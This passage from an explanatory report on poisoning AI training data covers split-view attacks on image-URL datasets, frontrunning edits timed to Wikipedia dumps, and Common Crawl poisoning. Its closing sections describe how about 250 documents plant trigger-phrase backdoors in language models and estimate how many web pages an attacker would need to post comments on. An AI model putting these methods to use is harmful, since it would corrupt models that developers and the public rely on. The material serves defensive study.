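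The reviewers could fairly call hash checks standard protection for files that are supposed to stay the same, but hash checks are less clearly a ready-made solution for web images, most of which seem to change for innocent reasons.

### Public logs of dataset lists

Users who check hashes still have to trust the maintainer's list. If someone broke into the maintainer's account, they could give one company a version with altered captions and hashes while everyone else received the correct version. The company's download would still pass the check because it would be compared with the altered hashes.

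Carlini and colleagues propose public logs modelled on certificate transparency, a system for detecting improper website certificates. Many organisations can issue certificates, and a mistake or break-in at one of them could let an attacker impersonate a website. Under certificate transparency, issuers record certificates in public logs, where a website's owner can look for certificates they did not request.

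A dataset log would record the entries (*url*, *c*, *h*) in a form that nobody could change without being detected. Certificate logs do this with a tree of hashes. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Changing any entry changes the final hash. To prove that an entry is included, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For the 408 million entries in LAION-400M, the proof would contain 29 hashes and take up less than a kilobyte.

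Users could compare the final hash to check that they all had the same list. They could also see when a maintainer corrected a caption or removed an expired domain. Carlini and colleagues suggest similar logs for snapshot datasets and for download programs, so that an attacker could not secretly give one user a malicious version of the software. They expect such logs to become more useful as several maintainers update the same dataset over time.

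A log does not ensure that its entries are accurate or that the original images were clean. If a maintainer adds a poisoned image, everyone will receive it, and the log will permanently record when it was added. That record would help investigators afterwards, but someone still has to examine the entries. A permanent record may also conflict with requests to remove the URL of a private photograph.

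### The government guidance of May 2025

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, which describes split-view poisoning by name. It treats the attack as a realistic threat from people with few resources and correctly explains that a new domain owner can replace the data a list points to. Its term "curators" includes the people who publish address-list datasets.

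The agencies ask these people to:

- publish a cryptographic hash for all the raw data in the list;
- download the data again periodically to look for changes;
- remove changed items or flag them for review;
- certify, as far as they can, that the dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it.

The guidance advises users to check the hashes as they download, discard anything that fails, and consider requiring the supplier to certify that the data contains no known compromised material.

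The NSA's recommendations do not discuss how many good images a strict check would discard. Periodic review could reduce the loss if maintainers approved harmless changes and published new hashes, but the guidance does not describe publishing new hashes. At five seconds per image, reviewing the 1.8 million changed images in CC3M would take 2,500 hours, and people would still miss many faint triggers. Certifying a dataset with hundreds of millions of scraped captions is even harder, since some captions will certainly be wrong.

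The document also recommends that users digitally sign a dataset once they have downloaded it, keep it in a database that records every change, and stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check. These steps make later tampering easier to detect, but they do not help if the husky replaced the apple before the download, because the user would be signing and protecting the wrong picture.

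## Stored copies and the withdrawal of LAION-5B

A maintainer can avoid the risk of a bad download by publishing the image files along with the captions. This makes the dataset a snapshot dataset, in which every user receives *x*, the file that the curator fetched at time *t*. Someone who later buys the dog breeder's domain can't change anyone's training set by replacing the picture. Carlini and colleagues call publishing the files the simplest defence against split-view poisoning. Their example is YFCC100M, which contains about 100 million photographs and videos that users of the photo site Flickr had shared under Creative Commons licences, which let other people copy and redistribute a work.

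Public Domain 12M, from 2024, stores its own copies of 12.4 million images that are free of copyright restrictions. Such collections are small compared with scraped datasets. YFCC100M has about 2% as many items as LAION-5B, and Public Domain 12M has about 0.2%. A Creative Commons licence covers only the photographer's rights, and the people in the photograph may not have agreed to its use.

### Why most maintainers publish links instead

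Carlini and colleagues think hosting is unrealistic for most large datasets because of cost, privacy and copyright. If the images took up 400 terabytes, storing them at two cents per gigabyte a month would cost $8,000 a month, and each complete download, at five cents per gigabyte, would cost another $20,000. A large company could afford this, but a non-profit that gives its work away might not. When a dataset is distributed as a list of addresses, the owners of millions of websites share the cost of the traffic, mostly without knowing it.

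The curator also has to handle privacy requests. If the dog breeder wants a photograph of themselves removed, deleting it from their own website is no longer enough. They have to find out that the archive exists and ask the curator to delete its copy.

Even a well-funded maintainer would need the right to copy the images. German courts have been considering the narrower question of whether a maintainer may briefly copy an image to build a list of links.

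### Kneschke v. LAION

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over one of his pictures. In the second half of 2021, LAION had downloaded a preview of the picture from a stock photo agency's website and used software to check that the image matched its description. LAION then published the link and description without the picture. These facts come from CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release.

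The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. According to *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court accepted that LAION had reproduced the photograph but held that Section 60d of the German Copyright Act allowed it. That section lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining, the use of automated analysis to obtain information such as patterns and correlations.

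The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, on two separate grounds:

- Section 60d applied because LAION is a non-commercial research organisation and building the dataset was research, even though companies could also use the result.
- Section 44b, which allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, applied because comparing a picture with its description was already an analysis of this kind. It made no difference whether training a model on the dataset would also count.

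Copyright holders can opt out of Section 44b, but for online works the opt-out must be machine-readable. The agency's website had a notice in ordinary prose prohibiting access by bots, and the court found that Kneschke had not shown that this was machine-readable in 2021. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* adds that the notice did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to interpret it. A court might treat the same notice differently for a 2026 download, since programs can now interpret such text easily.

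The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether the law justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that text and data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture at a time with its text. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining. The court may have to refer questions to the European Court of Justice because the German rules are based on an EU directive. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

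Neither Hamburg court ruled that LAION could store and distribute the photographs. Section 44b requires people to delete their copies once they no longer need them for the analysis. Section 60d lets research organisations share copies only with a defined group for joint research, or with individuals checking the quality of the research. So even if LAION wins, these rules would not cover a public archive of billions of other people's pictures. If it loses, publishing hashes could also become risky, because a maintainer has to download a picture to compute its hash.

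### The Stanford report

A curator who stores billions of scraped images may also be storing illegal ones. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and detected many hundreds of known instances (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023).

The researchers had to work without viewing the images, because US law does not allow most institutions to do so. Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel about the method in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team started with entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely unsafe and submitted their URLs to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may legally view such material,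 then checked the matches.

The team also used the image vectors published with the dataset to find further candidates, and ran a classifier to look for material not yet in any database. Finally, they compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Researchers examined more than 32 million LAION-5B entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Checking all 5.85 billion entries at PhotoDNA's default limit of five queries a second would have taken 37 years. The researchers found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

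Thiel calls the report's findings a significant undercount. About 30% of the addresses the researchers checked no longer worked, so people who had downloaded the images earlier might have illegal files that nobody could now find through the list.

LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) called this a temporary precaution and stressed that its datasets contained only links. It planned to restore them in late January, but the cleaned version of LAION-5B did not appear until 30 August 2024.

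### Removing links without pointing to them

Repositories that hold public datasets usually record every change, so if a few thousand entries were deleted, anyone could compare the new version with the old one and obtain a list of links to illegal images. Thiel told Hendrix that he had begun the project hoping to find and remove the links, but had trouble finding a way to do so without providing a guide to the material. The public logs that Carlini and colleagues propose would make it even harder to remove links without exposing them.

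LAION (2024) reports that C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such material from the internet, supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and that Thiel supplied 3,114 more. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed for LAION-5B in early 2023 to guard against replaced images, in response to research by Carlini and colleagues. This allowed LAION to remove illegal images without opening any links.

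LAION found and removed 2,236 matching entries, including the 1,008 that the Stanford report had confirmed. It lists 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches for its three sources, which add up to 2,861. It does not explain the difference, but some images were probably on more than one list. LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information.

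LAION rereleased the dataset as Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. For the research version, it removed about 65 million entries that its classifier and a keyword filter had marked as suspicious. For the "research-safe" version, it removed about 176 million, including most of the sexual content. In both versions, LAION removed the 2,236 links together with tens of millions of others, which hides them among the removed entries. LAION gives the new total as 5.53 billion entries, about 320 million fewer than the original, which is a larger drop than either set of removals accounts for.

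Every entry in Re-LAION-5B was already in LAION-5B. Someone who still has the old data can therefore delete whatever is missing from the new list, without downloading the images again or learning which deletions mattered.

LAION describes 2,236 as a strict upper bound on the links to known CSAM, and argues that it refutes estimates of many thousands. These claims are too strong, because cryptographic hashes miss any image that a website has resized or re-encoded. At least 1,400 of Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, and LAION does not say why. Hashes of known images also cannot detect material that no organisation has found yet. Thiel's "gut feeling" that the true number was two to five times what the team found is weak evidence too. The wider cuts probably removed some of the images that the hashes missed, but nobody knows how many.

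### Copies that nobody can recall

LAION urged people to delete LAION-5B or switch to the new version, but it cannot force them to. When LAION withdrew the dataset, 404 Media reported that many copies of its list of image links were circulating publicly. Withdrawing the list also did not delete images that people had already downloaded. Thiel thought nobody was quite sure what the law meant for a research group that had a thousand illegal images among almost 6 billion.

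Models trained on the old data also remain in use. Thiel considered them the larger source of harm, and his report recommended that, where feasible, platforms stop distributing models that are based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lack safety measures. But he said some researchers still needed the original data to study how that model had learned what it did.

Cleaning an old download by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B can also miss files. Suppose someone downloaded an illegal image in 2022, and the website replaced it with a placeholder before LAION computed its hashes in early 2023. LAION would have recorded the placeholder's hash, which wouldn't match the lists of known illegal material. Unless the address was on a list or the wider cuts removed the entry, the entry would remain in Re-LAION-5B and the user would keep the file. This is a split view in reverse, because the user downloaded the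 harmful file before the maintainer saw a harmless one at the same address.

Re-LAION-5B is still a list of addresses, so new domain owners can replace its images. LAION writes that the hashes from 2023 ensure that no unknown images can enter the dataset, but this is true only for people who turn on the hash check. LAION now requires people to state their affiliation before downloading either version, which should make it easier for LAION to contact them if it has to remove more entries.

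If LAION had hosted the images, it would have been distributing the illegal ones, and its archive would still have contained images that had since disappeared from the web. But it could have stopped all downloads at once. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data. It recommends checking images against lists of known material at collection, which works whether a dataset stores images or only links to them. Thiel believes that such checks could have excluded every known image before LAION published the dataset.

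### Stored copies compared with lists of hashes

The table compares the two defences, using the storage figures for CommonPool and the losses that Carlini and colleagues measured in CC3M.

| | Stored copy | Address list with hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 450 terabytes of images | About 0.4 terabytes of hashes |
| Legal exposure | The curator keeps and distributes every image | The maintainer copies each image briefly to compute its hash |
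| Data lost over time | Only what the curator removes | Two thirds of CC3M after five years |
| A website changes an image later | No effect | The user loses the image if they run the check, and may train on the new one if they don't |
| An image was already bad at collection | Every user receives it | Users receive it for as long as the website serves the same file |
| The publisher removes an item | Copies that users already have remain | Copies that users already have remain |

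A curator who hosts the files can also have someone else publish hashes of them, so users can detect tampering with the archive without losing any data. This works well for collections such as YFCC100M, whose licences allow redistribution.

A research organisation could privately keep the original files of scraped images and use them to investigate suspected attacks, as Carlini and colleagues did with the 2018 files from CC3M. But a complete private archive of LAION-5B from 2022 would have contained the illegal images, possibly including some that disappeared from the web before Thiel's team could look for them.

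## Edits timed to Wikipedia snapshots

A stored copy protects users from later changes, but it also preserves any errors present when it was made. Suppose someone edits Wikipedia's article on huskies to describe them as a breed of cat, and a volunteer restores the old text ten minutes later. If Wikipedia's software copied the article for a snapshot during those ten minutes, the snapshot will keep the false description even though the live article is correct.

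Wikipedia snapshots sometimes capture ordinary vandalism by accident. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker deliberately makes a malicious edit just before a scheduled snapshot. Carlini and colleagues introduced this attack in the same paper as split-view poisoning. Unlike the new owner of a lapsed domain, the attacker may have only a few minutes before someone reverts the edit, so the snapshot has to happen within that time.

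Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to scrape the live site, so developers use snapshots, or "dumps", from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, and all of the text in WikiText, a popular dataset. Its share of newer collections is much smaller. It makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the Dolma 3 training corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

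### How the 2022 dumps worked

In 2022, Wikimedia started a dump of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software sorted the articles by ID number, divided the list into blocks, and gave each block to one of several parallel jobs. Each job worked through its block in order at a nearly constant speed, and the dump took almost a day.

*Data dumps/FAQ*, Wikimedia's guide to the old system, explains that the software first wrote "stub" files, which listed pages and their revisions without any text. It later added the text of those revisions. If a stub listed the edit about cats, the dump would include that edit even if a volunteer had corrected the article before the software added the text.

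A dump made this way captures different articles at different times. An edit made at noon could be included because the job had not yet reached that article, while an edit made to another article at 9 a.m. could be too late. When Carlini and colleagues plotted the edits around the 1 June 2022 dump by article ID and time, the boundary between included and excluded edits formed a sawtooth pattern, with one tooth for each job.

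### Predicting when a job would reach an article

An attacker who knew only the date of the dump would have to keep a bad edit in place for most of a day. But the fixed order and steady speed made it possible to estimate the time for each article. Write *t*_0 for the start of the current dump and *t*_i for the time at which it captures article *i*, and add "prev" for the same times in the previous dump. If a job reaches each article about as long after the start as it did last time, then

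t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev).

For example, if the previous dump captured the husky article nine hours after starting, the next one should capture it about nine hours after starting.

Wikimedia published the start times, but not when a dump captured each article. Carlini and colleagues worked out those times from the edit history. A job must have captured an article after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that doesn't. For a rarely edited article, those two edits could be days apart. However, each job went through the articles in its block in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the range of possible times. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the ranges for each job.

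These reconstructed times were off by at most 27 minutes on average. The researchers used them to predict the next dump, and most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the times they reconstructed afterwards. They added the two errors and concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour, on average, of the true capture time. The jobs became slightly faster from one dump to the next, so the uncorrected predictions tended to be too late.

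### How quickly editors undo bad edits

Making malicious edits would be the most direct way to measure how long they last, but Carlini and colleagues considered this unethical. They used only Wikipedia's public records and made no edits.

The researchers took all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by common phrases in editors' comments. They assumed that each reversion had undone the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. An editor may have been undoing an older edit, so this method underestimates how long some bad edits lasted.

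About half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day, but 32% took more than an hour. An attacker's edit made an hour before the capture would therefore have had roughly a one-in-three chance of still being there, if editors treated it like the other edits they reverted.

### The 6.5% estimate

Carlini and colleagues then made a more cautious estimate, which allowed for some malicious edits being made too late to appear in the snapshot and others being made early enough for volunteers to revert them first.

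For each article, let *e*_i be the time of the malicious edit, which is the predicted capture time plus an adjustment *a* that is the same for every article. Let *l*_i and *h*_i be the earliest and latest times at which the dump could have captured the article, and let *r*(*e*_i, *h*_i) be the probability that someone reverts the edit before *h*_i. The estimated success rate over *n* articles is

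A(a) = (1/n) Σ [e_i ≤ l_i] · (1 − r(e_i, h_i)),

where the square bracket equals 1 if the edit comes no later than *l*_i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the dump captured the husky article sometime between 9:00 and 9:50. An edit made at 8:45 was certainly early enough, but the formula counts it only in proportion to its chance of lasting until 9:50. It counts an edit made at 9:10 as a failure, even though that edit would have succeeded if the capture happened at 9:30.

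If the adjustment makes edits earlier, fewer of them miss the snapshot, but volunteers revert more of them. The researchers tried a range of adjustments and concluded that, with the best one, an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia had no other defences.

This is much lower than one in three, mainly because the formula uses the least favourable time in each range. It also assumes the attacker tries only once per article. On the other hand, the researchers chose the best adjustment with hindsight, and the estimate ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users. They expected these limits and bans to keep a real attacker below 6.5%.

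The estimate is easier to interpret as the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could realistically alter. In the language-model experiments mentioned earlier, about 250 poisoned documents were enough. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 altered articles into a dump would take about 3,800 edits in roughly a day, and volunteers would very probably notice. An attacker targeting a handful of articles would attract much less attention but could not count on any particular edit getting through.

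Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it before the paper came out.

### Other languages

Wikipedia matters more as training data for languages with less text online. Google trained multilingual BERT entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. Carlini and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on 35 of the 39 non-English languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset often used to train multilingual models. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they could not get the relevant dumps, and Tagalog because it had too few edits for a reliable estimate.

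The estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of the 35 languages, the rate was higher than in English. The main reason seems to be that the timing was easier to predict. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy, which leaves less room for error, and it changes less between dumps, so the copying speed is steadier.

However, a low estimate does not show that a language's Wikipedia is safe. The researchers used edits to work out when each dump captured an article, and in a Wikipedia with few edits, the range of possible times is wide. The formula assumes the time in that range that is worst for the attacker, so it gives very low rates for some small Wikipedias, including Slovak and Slovenian. Edit limits and bans would reduce the rates in every language.

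### Random order and delayed release

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the dumps. With either one, a bad edit would end up in a dump only if it survived longer than editors usually take to find it.

Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when a job would reach the husky article. If the dump takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours on average to remove a bad edit, the edit will be live for about a tenth of the dump. The share of articles protected is

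1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90,

or about 90%. English dumps already took nearly a day, so this would mainly require a change in the order.

The average of 2.5 hours is slightly too low to fit the researchers' other figures. If 10% of reversions take more than a day and another 22% take between an hour and a day, the average must be at least 2.6 hours and is probably well above that. Random order might therefore protect somewhat fewer than 90% of articles. It would also work less well against an attacker who used several accounts to restore the edit each time someone removed it.

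It makes more sense to compare the 10% of edits that would get past this defence with the roughly one-in-three chance that an edit made an hour before the capture would succeed without it. By that comparison, random order would prevent about two thirds of the successes. Carlini and colleagues' estimate without the defence is lower, at 6.5%, but this does not mean that random order would help attackers. Their figure comes from worst-case assumptions about timing, while the 10% is an average.

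The other proposal is to copy the articles as before but delay publishing them, so that Wikimedia can first update the stored copy with any reversions trusted editors make in the meantime. If someone changed the husky article five minutes before the capture and a trusted editor reverted the change that evening, the published dump would contain the corrected article.

With five minutes between edit and capture, editors would remove about half of the bad edits in time. Waiting a day would raise this to 90%. Wikimedia could not accept reversions from everyone during the wait, because an attacker could then delete accurate text from the snapshot.

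Waiting a day looks like the better choice because it works even if the attacker knows exactly when the capture will happen. It delays users by a day, which matters little to someone training a model for months. But the 90% figure is for English Wikipedia, and one day may be too short elsewhere. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted about 467 million reverted edits across all of Wikimedia's wikis. Editors had undone only 55% within 48 hours, and 13% had lasted more than a year.

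That count covers all years and includes any edit that was later undone by returning the page to its exact earlier text. Many of these edits were probably not vandalism. In several small editions of Wiktionary, Wikimedia's dictionary, more than 99% of reversions came in a later calendar month than the edit, which looks more like routine maintenance than a slow response to abuse. So the figures do not contradict the English ones, but they are a reason to measure each wiki separately before choosing how long to wait.

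### Edits that nobody reverts

These reversion times cover only edits that somebody eventually undid, so bad edits that nobody noticed are missing from the data. The 90% figure therefore means 90% of the bad edits that editors found, and the share of all bad edits would be lower.

An attacker could spend months making small changes to many articles, rather than an obviously false edit such as calling huskies cats. Each change would look reasonable to a human reader, but together they would teach a model a false association. If nobody reverts the changes, the attacker does not need to predict when the dump will happen. Copying the articles in random order does not help, because the text is there at every possible capture time, and waiting a day does not help, because there is no reversion to apply.

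Carlini and colleagues also point out that attackers could choose articles that few people watch or languages with few moderators. Waiting longer would help with changes that editors are slow to notice, but not with those they consider legitimate.

### Wikimedia's exports in 2026

Wikimedia has since built a new export system, but not to prevent poisoning. The task *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public project tracker, lists the system's aims as guaranteed service levels and the ability to turn off the old XML export.

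On 12 January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish its new MediaWiki Content File Exports alongside the old XML dumps and to produce both only once a month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The dump due on 20 January did not appear, and a user complained that this had broken their work without warning. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now recommends the new exports and labels the old dumps as deprecated.

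Wikimedia still runs the old job that produces "pages-articles", a file with the current text of articles but without most discussion pages. A developer wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that there was no plan to remove the job. The file is probably the most convenient one for someone who wants text for a language model, and anyone who still uses it may face the problem that Carlini and colleagues described. But Wikimedia has moved the old jobs to different infrastructure, so the timing of those jobs in 2022 may no longer be a good guide. No published measurement seems to show whether the predictions would still work.

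The new exports get their text differently. In the original design, outlined in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, a stream of page changes feeds a set of tables, and another program writes the XML files from those tables. According to a February 2026 comment on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia updates the table of page histories hourly and reconciles it daily. It updates a separate table of current page versions once a day, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*.

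On the 1st of each month, the export jobs read these tables instead of the live database. In a 2025 test, exporting the full history of English Wikipedia took about 26 hours, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*. Under the old system, a run that long would have spread the capture times over more than a day. Under the new one, when a job reaches the husky article should matter much less than when the table last received an edit.

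The developers also wanted a more consistent snapshot. The old parallel jobs could read the database in states about a second apart, which was enough to cause discrepancies between files. A developer wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that they could not fix this in the existing system and wanted to fix it in the replacement.

Consistent snapshots do not necessarily make frontrunning harder. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement an Airflow job that runs and publishes the XML dumps* records that the new code required a single cut-off date for all pages when a developer tested it in January 2024. If the 2026 exports also use one cut-off, the formula based on the previous dump is obsolete, but an attacker would not need it because every article would have the same capture time. Copying the articles in random order would then give no protection.

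The daily updates could make the timing less certain. If the table of current versions takes in a correction before the export reads it, the bad edit may never reach the file. The tasks don't give enough detail about the production system to determine this, so the redesign may or may not have removed the 2022 weakness. They also don't describe a waiting period for trusted reversions, although the original design allowed a delay of up to two days before publication, which would be long enough for one.

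Each new export also comes with a list of SHA-256 hashes, which Wikimedia added in *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (Wikimedia Phabricator). As with image datasets, the hashes cannot reveal a bad edit that was already in the file when Wikimedia computed them.

Users who download the full history could apply the waiting period themselves. The history includes earlier versions of each article and the times of the edits, so a program could choose the latest version that lasted at least a day. This would exclude the ten-minute edit to the husky article, no matter when it was made. It would also exclude some good recent edits and require processing far more text than the file of current articles, but a large developer could probably handle that.

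### Other feeds for AI developers

By January 2026, most major AI developers had signed up for Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which supplies Wikipedia's content in formats that are easier for companies to process. It offers a Snapshot API for bulk downloads, an On-demand API for the latest version of a single article, and a Realtime API that sends every change as it happens. Some of its feeds are also available with a free account.

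Signing up does not show which of these feeds a company uses for training, or whether it has stopped using the public dumps. The company may also want the data for search or for answering questions about current events.

Customers of the Snapshot API can choose when to refresh their copy, so an attacker may not know when to make an edit. The free datasets that Wikimedia Enterprise publishes are more like the old dumps, since everyone receives the same stored version. In May 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise updated one of these, a collection of English and French articles on the machine-learning data site Kaggle. A bad edit in that version would stay there until the next update.

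A company that uses the Realtime API would receive the edit about cats and, ten minutes later, the correction. If it applies every change, the error soon disappears from its copy. But it still has to choose when to take text for training, and it could wait a day before accepting each new version, as Carlini and colleagues suggested for the dumps.

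## Common Crawl and text with no verified original

A developer who uses Wikipedia can wait a day before accepting an edit to the husky article, because volunteers will probably correct a false one in the meantime. Most websites have no such volunteers. If a dog breeder's site describes huskies as cats, only the person who runs the site can correct the description, and that person may have written it.

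Language models learn mostly from ordinary websites. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Many of these collections come from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other public training sets, FineWeb and DCLM.

### What a matching hash proves

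LAION took only image addresses and alt-text from Common Crawl, but a developer who wants text can take it from the stored pages. Common Crawl is therefore a snapshot dataset for text. A later owner of the breeder's domain cannot change the stored text, though the next crawl may collect what that owner has written.

For an image list, a matching hash shows that the user's file is the same one the maintainer's software examined. Common Crawl has no previously checked version to compare against, because its crawler stores pages without anyone first checking whether they are accurate or were written to mislead a model. If the breeder's page already described huskies as cats when it was crawled, a matching hash would show only that users have the same copy of the false page.

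Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has neither a trusted "golden" snapshot to compare against nor a curator who can detect malicious edits. They add that web pages can change completely between crawls for innocent reasons, such as a shop rewriting its whole site, so a large change is only weak evidence of tampering. A developer could trust only certain domains, but they consider any such choice "ad-hoc at best".

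### Trusting what many sites repeat

They suggest that users could rely on agreement between websites instead, for example by trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many sites. A developer might apply the same rule to text, keeping the claim that huskies are dogs, which appears on thousands of sites, and dropping the claim that they are cats. An attacker would then have to poison many similar sites.

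The weakness is that one person can own many websites. Researchers paid an average of $7.30 for lapsed domains in 2019, and at that price a hundred domains would cost $730. Carlini and colleagues compare this problem to reaching agreement in blockchains, where participants who don't trust each other have to maintain a shared record.

Such a rule would also discard a lot of good text. If only one biologist has written about a rare snake, no other page will confirm the account, while many pages will repeat a popular myth. Sites often copy each other or publish the same news agency story, so pages that seem to agree may all draw on a single writer. A program would also have to recognise when two differently worded passages make the same claim.

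Carlini and colleagues did not test the idea. They note that any solution would have to account for how developers process the content and resolve conflicts during training, and they leave this to future work.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

The figure of about 250 poisoned documents, mentioned earlier, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Previous studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share soon becomes more than an attacker could realistically control. For the largest model in this study, 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens (words and word fragments). Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

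The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model's training text had about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest model got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

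The backdoor was supposed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document started with a piece of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random text a high one. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

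With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and again success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had read, not their share. They continued training Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The results were similar when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the switch to German work more than 80% of the time,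 whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

These results don't show whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more complicated behaviour. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. When the researchers continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor slowly became less reliable. A short round of training on German questions with English answers then reduced its success to almost zero. That test favoured the defender because it targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know.

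Souly and colleagues also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, argues that a real attacker would find it harder to get documents included than to produce enough of them, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

### From a comment box to a training set

A split-view attacker can work from a published list, but someone who wants to poison Common Crawl can't be sure their text will reach the training data. The crawler may never visit their page, the text extractor may drop the relevant passage, and the developer's filters may remove the whole document.

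In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text that an attacker posts in public comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities, each assuming that the previous step has succeeded.

| Step | How the researchers estimated it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | Looked for signs of comment software on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl | 0.034 |
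| Text extraction keeps the new comment | Replaced comments in stored pages with test comments and ran the same extraction program as Dolma 3 | 0.719 |
| The document passes the filters | Applied Dolma 3's filters for format, language and quality | 0.055 |

The probability that a comment reaches the training set is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) To get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, an attacker would therefore have to try about 250/0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

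These pages are chosen at random from the crawl, and about 97% of them have no comments, so the attacker would post on a little over 6,000 pages. This is feasible with automated software if the websites accept the comments.

Graf and colleagues counted any page with comment software as open to the attacker, but only 84,429 of the 372,883 such pages in their breakdown accepted comments from people without an account. If the attacker could use only pages that allow this, the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments. To avoid harming real websites, the researchers posted only on their own test sites, which had the default settings of WordPress, a popular publishing program.

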